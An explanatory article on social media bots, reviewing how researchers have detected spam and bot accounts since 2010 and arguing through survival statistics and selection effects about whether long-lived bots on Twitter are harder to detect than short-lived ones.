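# Why long-lived social bots may be harder to detect than short-lived ones

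## What social bots are and how the first detectors worked

A social bot is a social media account run partly or wholly by software. The software may post, repost, like posts, reply or follow other accounts. Platforms remove many bots within days or weeks of their creation, but some stay active for months or years. Computer scientists began publishing detectors around 2010, built mostly from data on accounts that sent spam. Whether those detectors work as well on long-lived bots depends partly on what they were designed to detect.

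### Bots, spam accounts and the cases in between

Researchers have no agreed definition of a social bot. *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2016) gives a strict one, describing an algorithm that produces content and interacts with people while "trying to emulate and possibly alter their behavior". *Exploring social bots* (2024) collects several looser definitions that don't require imitation, including one that covers any account controlled by software and others that allow partial control. *Social Bots* (Grimme and colleagues, 2017) uses the term for both fully automated accounts and those that people partly steer. The broad sense suits detection research better, because an observer can look for automation without guessing at anyone's motives.

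Many bots in this sense are harmless, such as those that collect news or answer customers' questions. *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) gives the example of RemindMeTweets, a defunct account that reminded people of a post after a delay they chose. Bots like these rarely hide what they are, and Cresci (2020) remarks in *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* that finding them poses no challenge. Researchers have therefore focused mostly on malicious bots that try to pass as people.

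"Bot" describes how someone controls an account, while "spam account" describes the account's purpose. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (Ferrara, 2022) distinguishes the two, since either a person or a program can run a promotional account. The survey also lists three other kinds of account that may or may not involve bots: fake followers, which customers buy to look popular; trolls, which are often human operators pushing an agenda, as at Russia's Internet Research Agency; and compromised accounts, which real users created and somebody else took over.

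Researchers use the term "cyborg" for accounts that mix software with human work. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, point out that nobody has settled how much automation makes a person a cyborg, or how much human intervention makes a bot one. They ask how to classify a news organisation such as the BBC, whose accounts may post automatically with occasional human oversight. Paid "clickworkers" also blur the line between bots and people. They like and share on order, much as a bot would, but a filter that looks for automation may well not flag them, since they are human.

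### How platforms remove accounts

A platform can first stop a bot at registration, by requiring a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs) or refusing a sign-up that looks automated. This step can stop most of the fake accounts a platform catches. In LinkedIn's 2019 figures, it stopped 19.5 million of 21.6 million, according to MSPoweruser's *LinkedIn blocked 19.5 million fake accounts from being created*. The company caught another 2 million before any member had reported them and 67,000 after a report. Reports therefore led to only about 3% of the removals among accounts that got past registration, even though the company told Fortune (2019) that its members are especially likely to spot and report fake profiles. The figures cover only accounts LinkedIn caught, so outsiders cannot use them to work out how many fake accounts remained.

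Once an account is live, automated checks can compare its behaviour with the platform's rules. *Don't Follow Me* (Wang, 2010) started from Twitter's 2009 rules, which listed several grounds for suspicion: following many accounts while having few followers, posting the same thing repeatedly, posting mainly links, and attaching unrelated posts to a popular topic.

Twitter users could also report an account by clicking a button or posting a public complaint addressed to "@spam". Wang searched for these public complaints and found that most were hoaxes or spam themselves.

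Platforms also purge accounts in batches. Twitter admitted in 2009 that it had accidentally suspended legitimate users during one clean-up. (Suspension means removal by the platform, not deactivation by the owner.) Later purges have often followed investigations of whole groups of accounts. LinkedIn's filing to the state of California for late 2024 describes a team that looks for coordinated abuse and a process for members to appeal restrictions.

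### How a classifier learns, and how researchers score it

Most academic detectors are classifiers, programs that learn from accounts somebody has labelled as bot or human and then classify new ones. A script turns each labelled account into a row of numbers called features, such as posts per day or the share of posts with a link. A learning algorithm then searches for combinations of features that separate the bots from the humans. The researchers test the trained classifier on labelled accounts they held back, comparing its output with the labels.

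When researchers have few labelled accounts, they usually split them into ten parts, train a classifier on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. All the 2010 studies described below did this. The test accounts come from the same collection as the training accounts, so a good result means that the classifier works on accounts like those it learned from, but it may do worse on other kinds.

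The counts below are invented. They suppose 10,000 accounts, of which 3% are bots.

| | Flagged as bot | Passed as genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual bots | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Genuine accounts | 194 | 9,506 | 9,700 |

Recall is the share of bots that the detector flags, here 240 of 300, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are bots, here 240 of 434, or about 55%. The false positive rate is the share of genuine accounts that the detector wrongly flags, here 194 of 9,700, or 2%. Even at that rate, nearly half the flagged accounts belong to genuine users, because genuine users are so much more common than bots. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is over 97% in this example, but a program that never flagged anyone would also be 97% accurate.

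These numbers depend on a threshold. Botometer, a public tool for scoring Twitter accounts, has rated accounts from 1 (probably human) to 5 (probably a bot), and its users choose the score at which an account counts as a bot. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) found that earlier studies had used thresholds from 2.5 to 4. A lower threshold catches more bots but also flags more genuine users.

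Researchers often compare classifiers by their AUC, which doesn't depend on choosing a cutoff score. The AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random bot above a random genuine account, so guessing gives 50%. Botometer's first version, Bot or Not?, had an AUC above 95% on a dataset from 2011, though Ferrara and colleagues warned in a footnote that newer and more sophisticated bots might well lower it.

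### The detectors of about 2010

A classifier can learn to recognize spam accounts only after someone has found examples. In *Uncovering Social Spammers*, Lee, Caverlee and Webb (2010) found them by setting up decoy profiles, or "social honeypots", and recording which accounts approached. Their 51 decoys on MySpace, then a large social network, received unsolicited friend requests from 1,570 profiles in four months, and a second set on Twitter collected 500 users in 2009.

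Stringhini, Kruegel and Vigna (2010), in *Detecting Spammers on Social Networks*, ran 900 decoy accounts for about a year, 300 each on Facebook, MySpace and Twitter. The decoys contacted nobody and accepted every request. On Twitter, 361 of the 397 accounts that approached them were spammers. On Facebook, only 173 of 3,831 were, because real people also send requests to strangers, so the researchers had to sort the contacts by hand. Decoys also miss bots that never approach strangers.

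The teams settled on similar signals. Stringhini and colleagues used six features:

- how many accounts a user followed compared with how many followed back
- the share of messages with links
- how alike the messages were
- whether the same first names kept recurring among the user's friends
- the number of messages sent
- the number of friends

Wang took each account's 20 latest posts and counted exact duplicates (after removing usernames, topics and links), posts with links, and posts that mentioned other users. Wang also used follower counts and a "reputation" score, which divides an account's followers by the sum of its followers and the accounts it follows. An account that has 100 followers and follows 900 others scores 0.1. Lee and colleagues used much the same information, plus the words of the posts and the age of the account. Slightly earlier, Benevenuto and colleagues had trained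 a classifier to find spammers and promoters among YouTube's users, and Wang cites their work as a forerunner.

Between March and June 2010, Stringhini and colleagues ran their classifier on 135,834 Twitter profiles and sent the 15,932 it flagged to Twitter, which judged 75 to be mistakes and deleted the rest. By Twitter's judgment, the classifier's precision was 99.5%. Its recall was probably much lower. The researchers checked 100 accounts that the classifier had passed as legitimate and found six spammers. If the same rate held for all of the roughly 120,000 accounts it passed, it missed about 7,200 spammers and caught only about 69% of the total, though a sample of 100 makes this a rough estimate. Dark Reading's *Spamdetector sniffs out spammer accounts, which Twitter then deletes* described the detector, which the team later opened to the public as a free service.

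Wang's detector flagged 392 of about 25,800 accounts, and 348 of those proved to be spam, a precision of 89%. Its recall of 92% comes from a hand-labelled set of about 500 accounts. Only about 3% of these, or around fifteen, were spam, so each one changes the recall by several points.

Lee and colleagues reached 99% accuracy on MySpace in cross-validation, but a classifier trained on the same profiles had a precision of about 70% on a larger crawl. They attributed this to a difference in dates, since the decoys had run from late 2007 and the crawl included profiles from 2006. On Twitter, precision rose from 75% to 82% as they added newly confirmed spammers to the training data.

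The studies disagree about which signals matter. Wang found reputation the most useful of the follower-based features, although only 30% of the spam accounts followed large numbers of people. The others could get attention by mentioning users in posts. Lee and colleagues ranked the ratio of following to followers among their weakest features. Their strongest included account age, the words of the posts and the frequency of links. Both studies used small labelled sets, so I would be surprised if either ranking were very stable.

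These teams' classifiers also learned from accounts labeled "spam" or "not spam", so they weren't strictly detecting bots. Stringhini and colleagues assumed that most spam accounts were automated and used the terms bot and spam account interchangeably. Lee and colleagues found that about 20% of the Twitter accounts they flagged were bots posting through the site's programming interface, though that count may have missed other kinds of automation.

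The signals make sense for an account that starts spamming at once. It has to reach strangers before anyone has a reason to follow it, so it follows many people and few follow back. It has one thing to sell, so it repeats itself and links to the same site. These signs can all show up within its first 20 posts.

Some of the features also count a long history in an account's favour. Stringhini and colleagues treated hundreds of sent messages, or thousands of friends, as evidence that an account was legitimate, because most of their spam bots sent fewer than 20 messages in total. A bot that keeps posting for a year will send hundreds of messages without any attempt at disguise, though the rest of its behaviour may still give it away.

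Early evidence suggested that bots that sent fewer messages lasted longer. Stringhini and colleagues grouped their spam accounts into campaigns by the sites they advertised. Bots in one campaign sent 0.79 messages a day and lived 25 days on average, while those in another sent 0.08 and lived 135 days. In the longest-lived campaign they describe, bots lived 198 days on average, posted rarely, and sent mostly messages that were not spam. The comparison covers only a handful of campaigns, which also differed in other ways, so it cannot show that sending fewer messages caused the bots to last longer.

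### What "harder to detect" can mean

Those 198-day bots lasted a long time on Twitter, yet the researchers had found them. "Harder to detect" can mean that the platform takes longer to remove an account, that a classifier misses it more often, or that people fail to recognise it. Evidence for one of these does not necessarily support the others.

Cresci reports separately how well platforms, human users and a classifier detected successive generations of bots. In one comparison, platforms had removed 60% of the older bots but 5% of the newer ones. Hundreds of tech-savvy users recognised older bots 91% of the time and newer ones 24% of the time, and a classifier designed for the second generation failed on the third. "Older" here refers to an earlier design, not to how long an account had been running, so these figures do not settle whether accounts become harder to detect as they age.

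Late removal is an especially poor sign that a bot is well disguised, because it depends on how hard the platform looks for bots. In the decoy study by Stringhini and colleagues, spam accounts lasted an average of four days on Facebook and 31 days on Twitter. MySpace deleted none of its spam accounts during the study, although all of them displayed their spam on their profile pages. An honest news bot may also run for years because nobody wants to remove it.

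Removal also affects what a classifier study can measure. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* obtained scores for only two-thirds of 96,836 accounts that had endorsed cancer misinformation. Of the full set, 14.2% had already been suspended and another 13.3% no longer existed. Recall estimated from the remaining accounts leaves out the bots the platform had already caught.

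There is good reason to expect long-lived bots to be easier to detect, because an older account has posted more, has had longer to repeat its habits, and has given more people the chance to report it. Botometer, as Ferrara describes it, fetches hundreds of an account's posts and mentions and computes over a thousand features from them, which is more than a new account can supply. But the extra history helps only if the detector uses it and the bot's habits differ from a person's. A bot that posts once a day for two years leaves about 730 posts, of which Wang's detector would have read only the last 20.

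## Measuring how long bots survive

Researchers measure a bot's lifespan as the time between two dates, but they choose different dates. Some count from when the account registers, others from when it first posts. The end date may be when the platform suspends the account, when the owner deactivates it, or when it stops posting. Depending on the dates chosen, the same bot can have a lifespan of one day or more than a year.

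### When the clock starts and stops

Registration is usually the easier start date to find, because Twitter listed it for every account. But many bots sit unused at first. *The Role of the Underground Economy in Social Network Spam and Abuse* (Thomas, 2013) examined 100,000 spam accounts and found that 56% began posting on the day they registered, while 12% waited more than a week and 5% more than a month. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (Elmas, 2023) found much longer waits among bots that pushed slogans onto Twitter's list of trending topics. Of the bots that still existed in February 2023, 65% joined their first attack more than a year after registering.

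The end date is harder to establish. Twitter's data interface showed whether the company had suspended an account, but not when. *How does Twitter account moderation work?* (Pierri, Luceri and colleagues, 2022) therefore used the date of the last tweet by a suspended account, or the last one directed at it, as the suspension date. This underestimates the lifespan of an account that went quiet long before Twitter suspended it. *Twitter Newcomers* (Cola, Mazza and Tesconi, 2023) estimated the date more closely by checking every account on a schedule.

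An account's disappearance from a sample of tweets is a poor proxy for suspension. In *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, Elmas (2026) searched a 1% sample of all tweets for accounts that people had looked up on Botometer between 2020 and 2023. In August 2026, Elmas checked 2,500 accounts that had vanished from the sample after the look-up and 2,500 that had stayed. The platform had suspended 11.0% of the vanished accounts and 13.3% of the others. Many of the vanished accounts had simply stopped posting. Among those whose posts were still visible, 29% stopped for good within a year of vanishing and 50% within three years.

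*Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (2026) counts Reddit's bots by when they were created and last seen. The number of active bots began to fall in early 2022, more than a year before Reddit announced that it would charge for access to its API. The date a bot was last seen doesn't show whether Reddit removed it or its owner switched it off. The presence of moderation and utility bots stayed fairly stable over the years. This may be because useful bots last, but it could also be because new bots steadily replaced old ones.

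### Accounts that outlast the study

Some accounts are still active when a study ends, so their full lifespans are unknown. Leaving them out makes lifespans look far too short. Suppose each of 100 bots has a 1% chance of being suspended each day, so a bot lasts 100 days on average. A researcher who watches them for 30 days will see about 26 suspended, and those 26 will have lasted about 15 days on average. That average leaves out the other 74 bots, which are the longer-lived ones.

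Counting the survivors' time as well fixes this. Over those 30 days, the 100 bots spend a total of about 2,600 days under observation, since each bot stops adding days once it is suspended. Dividing 26 suspensions by 2,600 days gives the true rate of 1% a day. This rate, called the hazard, is the chance that the platform will suspend a still-active account in the next day. Unlike an average lifespan, it can be calculated before every bot has been suspended.

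A study's end date can also create a false trend in lifespans. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) measured the time between the first and last actions of 15,082 accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The median was two and a half minutes, and about 24% of the accounts lasted at least a day. The mean fell from 85 hours for the earliest arrivals to 0.7 hours for the latest. But an agent that joined an hour before the data ended could not have a measured lifespan of more than an hour, so the mean would have fallen even if later arrivals stayed active just as long.

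### Three measurements from Twitter

The best-known figures come from Thomas, Grier and colleagues (2011), in *Suspended Accounts in Retrospect*. Between August 2010 and March 2011, they collected 1.8 billion tweets containing links. They waited two weeks, then asked Twitter which of the 32.9 million accounts that posted them it had suspended. Twitter had suspended 1.1 million, and 93 of the 100 they checked by hand were spammers. They then measured the time from first to last tweet for a sample of 100,000 suspended accounts that had registered during the study. By that measure, Twitter suspended 77% within a day of their first tweet and 92% within three days.

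The longest-lived account in the sample lasted 178 days. The study ran for only 199 days, which was too short to observe a bot lasting a year.

The 77% also covers only the spam accounts that Twitter caught. Thomas describes a check of 200 accounts that Twitter had not suspended, 12 of which were clearly spammers. If that rate held across all the unsuspended accounts, Twitter had missed about 1.9 million spam accounts and caught only 37% of the total. It would then have suspended about 28% of all spam accounts within a day. Because the sample was small, the share caught could be anywhere from about a quarter to just over half.

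For *Badly Evolved?*, Alfifi and Caverlee (2017) had access to every Arabic tweet of 2015, about 9.3 billion tweets from 26.7 million accounts. Twitter eventually suspended 6.2 million of those accounts, or 23%. About 90% of the suspended accounts were gone within 40 days of registering, though some lasted for years.

These accounts seem to have lasted much longer than those in the earlier study, where 92% were gone in three days. Part of the gap arises because Alfifi and Caverlee counted from registration, while Thomas and colleagues counted from the first tweet. Since 12% of the earlier spam accounts waited more than a week before posting, fewer than 90% of them can have been gone within a week of registering. Alfifi and Caverlee suggest that spammers may have become more sophisticated, or that Twitter policed Arabic content less well. Their data also include accounts that promoted terrorism,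 which Twitter may have handled differently from spam.

The studies also use "long-lived" for very different lengths of time. Thomas describes a group of "long-lived" accounts that tweeted at a modest rate and lasted a median of seven days. Alfifi and Caverlee reserve the term for accounts that registered in 2015, tweeted in at least six different months of that year and were later suspended. They found 17,909 of them. Their short-lived accounts lasted 30 days or less, so most of Thomas's "long-lived" accounts from 2011 would have counted as short-lived.

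Cola and colleagues started with newly registered Twitter accounts rather than suspended ones. They detected accounts an average of 16 seconds after registration and collected 510,841 of them between April 15 and May 1, 2020. They followed each one for 21 days and checked it again in May 2022. Their data therefore include accounts that never posted, which a collection of tweets would miss.

Twitter suspended 24.5% of these accounts in the first 21 days, and their owners deactivated another 4.3%. Over the next two years Twitter suspended only 16,673 more. Nobody had labelled the accounts as bots or human, so these figures describe the survival of new accounts in general. After two years, Cola and colleagues ran Botometer on the 56,525 surviving accounts that had posted at least 20 times, and about 65% scored as likely bots. That would be around 37,000 long-lived bots, but a classifier's score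 is weak evidence about an individual account, and the researchers did not check these accounts by hand.

### A sample that makes suspended accounts look old

Another way of collecting accounts gives nearly the opposite result. In *On Twitter Purge*, Chowdhury, Allen and colleagues (2020) listed 560 million followers of the 100 most-followed Twitter accounts in early August 2018 and looked them up again in September. Twitter had suspended 2.4 million of them, and more than 60% of those were at least two years old. They contrast this with the short lives of earlier spam accounts and conclude that abuse on Twitter had changed.

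It may have, but their method would find mostly old accounts in any case. An account that registered after the first look and was suspended before the second could not appear in the data. Suppose that Twitter suspends 100 one-day-old bots and 10 two-year-old bots every day, so two-year-old bots make up 9% of suspensions. Over the 38 days between the two looks, Twitter suspends 380 two-year-old bots, all of which existed at the first look. It also suspends 3,800 one-day-old bots, but only about 100 of them existed at the first look. The researcher would conclude that 79% of suspended bots are two years old.

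An account's age at suspension also differs from how long it was active. The 2.4 million included 54,266 accounts from a single month in 2014 that followed exactly seven others and had never posted. Chowdhury and colleagues consider them a botnet, a group of bots under common control.

### How quickly the hazard falls

The figures from Cola and colleagues allow an estimate of the hazard, the share of remaining accounts suspended each day. In the first 21 days, Twitter suspended about 125,200 accounts over about 9.6 million account-days, a hazard of 1.3% a day. Over the next two years, it suspended 16,673 over about 245 million account-days, a hazard of 0.007% a day, or roughly 200 times lower.

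This average hides a very uneven three weeks. The hazards below are estimates from the study's published counts and percentages.

| Time since registration | Suspensions | Hazard per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | about 5,000 | 1.0% |
| Days 2–14 and 18–21 | about 5,300 | 0.07% |
| Days 15–17 | about 115,000 | 9% |
| Day 22 to two years | 16,673 | 0.007% |

About 92% of the early suspensions fell on days 15 to 17, most of them within a few hours on day 16. Only 1.2% of these accounts had tweeted, liked a post or followed anyone since their first day. Cola and colleagues suspect that Twitter froze them soon after registration and removed them in bulk two weeks later. If so, Twitter had acted against nearly a quarter of all new accounts by the end of day 1, and the hazard for accounts that got through that day without a freeze was already down to about 0.07%. It later fell about tenfold.

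Even a tenfold fall in the hazard is large. It is consistent with bots becoming harder to detect as they age, but it could have other causes.

### Selection by survival

Suppose 1,000 bots register on the same day. Of these, 800 are crude and each has a 10% chance of removal every day, while the other 200 are careful and each has a 0.2% daily chance. Neither the bots' behaviour nor the platform's checks change over time.

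| Day | Crude bots left | Careful bots left | Careful share | Average hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 200 | 20% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 279 | 196 | 41% | 6.0% |
| 30 | 34 | 188 | 85% | 1.7% |
| 60 | 1 | 177 | 99% | 0.3% |

After 30 days, the careful bots' share of the survivors has risen from 20% to about 85%. After 60 days, the average hazard has fallen nearly thirtyfold, only because the crude bots are gone. This is selection by survival, in which removing the members that are easiest to catch changes the makeup of a population without changing any individual member.

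Selection can also make a classifier look worse on old accounts. If a classifier catches 90% of crude bots and 30% of careful ones, its recall is 78% on the day they register and about 39% a month later. Old bots really are harder to detect in this example, but only because a larger share of them are careful, and the careful ones were just as hard to catch on day 1.

### Dormant accounts and checks on new ones

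Platforms have little reason to suspend inactive accounts. Of the 326,075 accounts that Cola and colleagues found still enabled after two years, only 17% had posted 20 times or more. The low suspension rate among older accounts may therefore be due largely to people who signed up and lost interest, and to bots that nobody had yet used.

Platforms may also aim their checks at new accounts. More than 40% of the suspensions on day 1 came within 20 minutes of registration, which suggests automatic screening. A bot that passes this screening may face less scrutiny afterwards, even if its behaviour shows that it is a bot.

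Pierri and colleagues' data on tweets about the invasion of Ukraine help test the dormancy explanation, because every account in them had posted. Twitter suspended 14% of the 863,017 accounts registered during the nine weeks of collection and about 1.2% of the 14.1 million older accounts. In their data on the 2022 French election, the figures were 8.8% for new accounts and about 0.7% for older ones. The risk of suspension therefore falls with age even among accounts that post, so dormancy cannot be the whole explanation.

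Pierri and colleagues also compared new and old suspended accounts that had sent similar numbers of tweets. Twitter had still suspended the new ones sooner, at a median of one day after registration, and the researchers suggest that it may have used account age as a signal. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that suspended users in a one-day sample from September 2022 tended to have recently created accounts and low reputations.

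But selection would produce all of these results too, since the older accounts had already survived years of checks. The lifespan comparison is also weakened because, as Pierri and colleagues point out, accounts that registered near the end of the study had less time to show a long lifespan.

Selection almost certainly explains part of the fall in hazard, because it requires only that some bots are easier to catch than others. How much the other explanations contribute is unknown. To measure this, researchers would have to run one unchanging detector on the same bots at several ages. If selection explained the whole fall, each bot's score would stay about the same as it aged, and the survivors would be those that scored low from the start.

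### Long-lived by definition

Alfifi and Caverlee define long-lived accounts as those that Twitter suspended late. By definition, then, Twitter was late to detect these accounts, or at least to act on them, so it would be circular to cite them as evidence that platforms are slow to find long-lived bots.

The definition doesn't establish whether another detector would have missed the long-lived accounts. Alfifi and Caverlee concluded that most of the ones they studied were detectable early in life.

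A collection of suspended accounts also leaves out bots that Twitter never caught, however long they have been running, and a study that compares suspended accounts with "legitimate" ones may even count these bots as legitimate. If the bots that escape suspension are the best disguised, a study of suspended ones will underestimate how hard long-lived bots are to detect.

Researchers can avoid this problem by first identifying bots through some means other than suspension, then measuring how long they last. Researchers did this in 2010 with decoy accounts, which caught spam accounts that approached strangers.

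Researchers can also start from accounts that the public suspects of being bots, though this is a rougher method. Elmas selected 801 accounts that at least five people had looked up on Botometer on a single day. By August 2026, three years or more after the look-ups, the platform had suspended 22.3% of them, compared with an estimated 12.9% of looked-up accounts in general. Frequent look-ups don't prove that an account is a bot, since Elon Musk's account drew the most.

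### Bots that Twitter left in place

The Turkish bots are the strongest evidence that many bots last, because Elmas identified them by an unusual posting pattern. Many accounts at once posted strings of random Turkish words with a slogan attached, then deleted the posts almost immediately, though Twitter's trending list still counted them. Almost nobody would do this by hand, and Elmas could recognise the pattern whether or not Twitter ever suspended the account.

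Elmas found 212,916 such bots active between 2015 and 2022, and checked 195,116 of them in February 2023. Twitter had suspended 22%. Another 19% no longer existed, perhaps because their operators had deactivated them, and 59% were still there. Some of the remaining accounts may have stopped attacking. Others may belong to real people and have been taken over only for a time, which would help explain their survival.

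Twitter removed or disabled these bots mostly in waves, and operators soon replaced them with other accounts, many registered long before. The attacks were still going on in April 2023, eight years after they began, although many of the individual bots had been active for only part of that time. Thomas and colleagues saw the same pattern on a smaller scale in 2010 and 2011, when one advertising campaign ran for seven months on about 16,000 accounts. A persistent operation can therefore run on short-lived accounts, so its length is not a measure of how long each account lasts.

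The waves matter because selection works only if some bots are more likely to be caught than others. Elmas found that about 40% of the bots were gone whether they had taken part in one attack or more than 20, and inferred that Twitter paid little attention to how active a bot was. If removal were that indiscriminate, the survivors would mostly be lucky, and no harder to detect than the bots Twitter removed.

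That inference is flawed because a bot that Twitter removes early has less time to attack, so a high attack count partly reflects long survival. This makes frequent attackers look safer from removal than they were, and it could hide a real tendency for Twitter to remove them first. A fairer test would count each bot's attacks over a fixed period, such as its first month of activity, and compare how long the busy and quiet bots survived afterwards.

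## How long-lived bots behave compared with short-lived ones

If platforms catch the crude bots first, long-lived bots should differ from short-lived ones from the start, whereas if operators change a bot's behaviour as it ages, the difference should appear later, within individual accounts. Researchers have compared long-lived and short-lived accounts on Arabic Twitter in 2015, among advertising bots active between 2009 and 2020, and in a network of pro-government bots during the Syrian civil war. Their findings partly agree about repetition but conflict on how much long-lived bots post.

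### Four groups of Arabic accounts

Alfifi and Caverlee made the most detailed comparison. They compared their 17,909 long-lived accounts, which had all tweeted in at least six months of 2015, with equally large random samples of short-lived accounts and legitimate accounts. Twitter had still not suspended the legitimate accounts in November 2016. A fourth group held 17,518 suspended accounts that volunteers had reported as supporters of the jihadist organisation ISIS.

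| Group | Accounts | Tweets in 2015 | Tweets per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived | 17,909 | 42.6 million | 2,380 |
| Short-lived | 17,909 | 14.1 million | 789 |
| Legitimate | 17,909 | 9.8 million | 546 |
| Pro-ISIS | 17,518 | 11.8 million | 676 |

The short-lived accounts tweeted more per day than the long-lived ones, although Alfifi and Caverlee describe the long-lived accounts as more active because they posted three times as many tweets each. A short-lived account had at most 30 days, so that group averaged at least 26 tweets a day. Tweeting in six different months takes at least four months, so the long-lived group averaged at most about 20 a day, or 6.5 if its accounts lasted the whole year.

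That average describes few short-lived accounts well. About half of all the suspended accounts in the data posted only one tweet, so a minority of very busy accounts probably sent most of the short-lived group's tweets. The six-month rule also distorts the long-lived group, because it leaves out accounts that lasted just as long but posted rarely.

That rule did not apply to the legitimate accounts. The researchers chose ones that had stopped tweeting by the last two months of 2015, so that each had an end date as well as a start date, and many of these may belong to people who tried Twitter briefly. The long-lived accounts had more followers than the other groups and followed more accounts, but they'd also had longer to build up both.

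The researchers identified six types of long-lived account with the help of a native Arabic speaker and a program that groups words by how often they occur together. The largest type, at 37%, posted about sport and news with spam links mixed in. Another 19% traded in followers and retweets, 12% promoted ISIS and similar groups, and 11% mixed religious posts with spam links. The rest posted sexual content or took the Saudi side in the war in Yemen. Nobody had labelled these accounts as bots, and people could have run many of them by hand.

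### Measuring repetition and predictable wording

To measure repetition, Alfifi and Caverlee compared each tweet with the ten before it from the same account. For each pair of tweets, they counted the different words that appear in both and divided by the number that appear in either. Self-similarity is the average of the ten results:

SS(t) = (1/10) × Σ |t ∩ tⱼ| / |t ∪ tⱼ|, summed over the ten previous tweets tⱼ

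Suppose an account posts "cheap phones on sale today" and later posts "cheap phones on sale now". The tweets share four of their six distinct words, so their similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. If the other nine earlier tweets share no words with the new one, the average over all ten, its self-similarity, is 0.067. An account that posts the same text every time scores 1. The group averages in the study were between about 0.05 and 0.12.

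Cross-entropy measures how unusual a tweet's wording is. For each month of 2015, the researchers built a language model, which here means a set of estimates of how likely each pair of neighbouring words was in that month's Arabic tweets. The formula averages over the pairs in a tweet:

H(t) = −(1/N) × Σ log P(bᵢ), summed over the tweet's N word pairs bᵢ

A three-word tweet has two word pairs. If their probabilities are 1/8 and 1/32, they contribute 3 and 5 using base-2 logarithms, and the tweet's cross-entropy is the average, 4. If both pairs had a probability of 1/1,024, it would be 10. A higher number means that other users used such wording less often that month.

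The accounts lasted for different lengths of time, so the researchers divided each account's lifespan into ten equal stages. A stage lasts at most three days for a short-lived account and roughly two to five weeks for a long-lived one.

### What the long-lived accounts did differently

Short-lived accounts repeated themselves much more than the other three groups did. On this measure, long-lived accounts looked more like legitimate users than like other suspended accounts. Short-lived accounts also put links in a larger share of their tweets than any other group.

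Alfifi and Caverlee are inconsistent about which accounts used hashtags most, naming the pro-ISIS accounts in one place and the short-lived ones in another. The long-lived accounts used fewer hashtags, at least until their last stages, and retweeted relatively little. The researchers suggest that these accounts avoided heavy retweeting to escape detection, but the operators' reasons can't be determined from the data.

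Wording separated the long-lived accounts from legitimate users much better than repetition did. The long-lived accounts had the lowest cross-entropy of any group throughout their lives, which means they used the most common word pairs. One possible reason is that spam itself makes some word pairs common. Suspended accounts sent 21% of all the tweets in the data, and if thousands of accounts post the same advertisement, its word pairs become frequent and the model assigns them a higher probability.

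Near the end of their lives, the long-lived accounts became more self-similar, used more hashtags, and received more mentions from other users. About 60% of them never received a mention, so the increase in mentions must come from a minority. The long-lived accounts' ratio of followers to accounts followed tended to rise over time but fluctuated. The researchers take the fluctuations as a possible sign of fake followers, which would disappear whenever Twitter suspended them in bulk.

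### The sleeper hypothesis

These late changes fit the idea that some long-lived accounts are "sleepers", which behave like ordinary users for most of their lives, until their operators switch them to spam or propaganda. If most long-lived bots were sleepers, no detector could find them early, because they would not yet behave differently from ordinary users.

The rise in repetition is weak evidence for this, because the researchers aligned the accounts by suspension date. If every spam account had occasional repetitive weeks at random, and Twitter tended to suspend accounts after such weeks, the average account would look more repetitive just before suspension even if no operator had switched anything on. The extra mentions are weak evidence for a similar reason, since attention from other users may have led to reports, and so to suspension, whether or not the account had changed.

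Other results count against the hypothesis. Sleepers should have moved from harmless topics to harmful ones, but when Alfifi and Caverlee analysed the tweets month by month, they found that the same topics kept recurring. The cross-entropy results are mixed. The researchers treat a late rise as a hint of sleeper behaviour, but the low level throughout as evidence against it, because the accounts' wording already differed from that of ordinary users in the first stage.

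They then tested the idea with classifiers. They used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and gave them seven features:

- cross-entropy
- self-similarity
- the share of tweets that mention other users
- how often the account mentions others compared with how often others mention it
- the ratio of followers to accounts followed
- the share of tweets with hashtags
- the share of tweets with links

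The classifier distinguished long-lived accounts from legitimate ones with 85% accuracy and an AUC of 93% when it used data from the accounts' whole lives. Language features contributed the most. The researchers also trained a separate classifier for each stage of life. The one for the first stage, which covers a long-lived account's first few weeks, already reached about 82% accuracy and an AUC of 90%.

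If most of the accounts had been sleepers, the first classifier should have done little better than guessing. Alfifi and Caverlee conclude that most had been "hiding in plain sight". That is a fair reading, and it suggests these accounts lasted more because of gaps in Twitter's checks than because of any late change in behaviour.

The test still does not rule out a minority of sleepers. If the classifier made the same number of mistakes on both groups, it missed about 18% of the long-lived accounts in their first stage, or about 3,200. With data from their whole lives, it would have missed about 2,700. These could include accounts that switched late as well as accounts that always looked ordinary. The researchers mention a small fraction of users who seemed to change for the worse.

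The test also covers only accounts that kept tweeting. An operator can leave an account silent until it is needed, and such an account would rarely have tweeted in six different months of 2015. Silent accounts of this kind existed among the Turkish trend bots. Most of those bots began operating more than a year after they registered, and Elmas found that many posted only what their campaigns required. *Discovery, Retrieval, and Analysis of 'Star Wars' botnet in Twitter* (2017) describes bots that posted a few tweets and then stayed inactive for years. Those bots may not have been held in reserve, since some were probably already serving as fake followers, which don't need to tweet.

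Newer work suggests that bots vary widely in how much their behaviour changes. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 32,000 bots and nearly 43,000 human accounts from published Twitter datasets. They turned each account's history into two strings of symbols, one for actions such as posting, replying and pausing, and one for content such as links and images. They then cut the strings into sets of four actions and measured each set's distance from everything the account had done before, where 0 means the same mix of symbols and 1 means nothing in common.

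Human accounts mostly had distances between 0.1 and 0.3 in every collection. For content, bots clustered lower in some collections, which fits a fixed routine, and higher in others. The researchers suggest that the erratic bots may have changed purpose or been trying to avoid detection. But a set of four actions may cover only a few minutes, so a bot that constantly alternates between two kinds of post could also score high. The measure shows how uneven an account's behaviour is, but does not by itself show that the account was inactive for a year and then resumed posting.

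### What early detection does and does not establish

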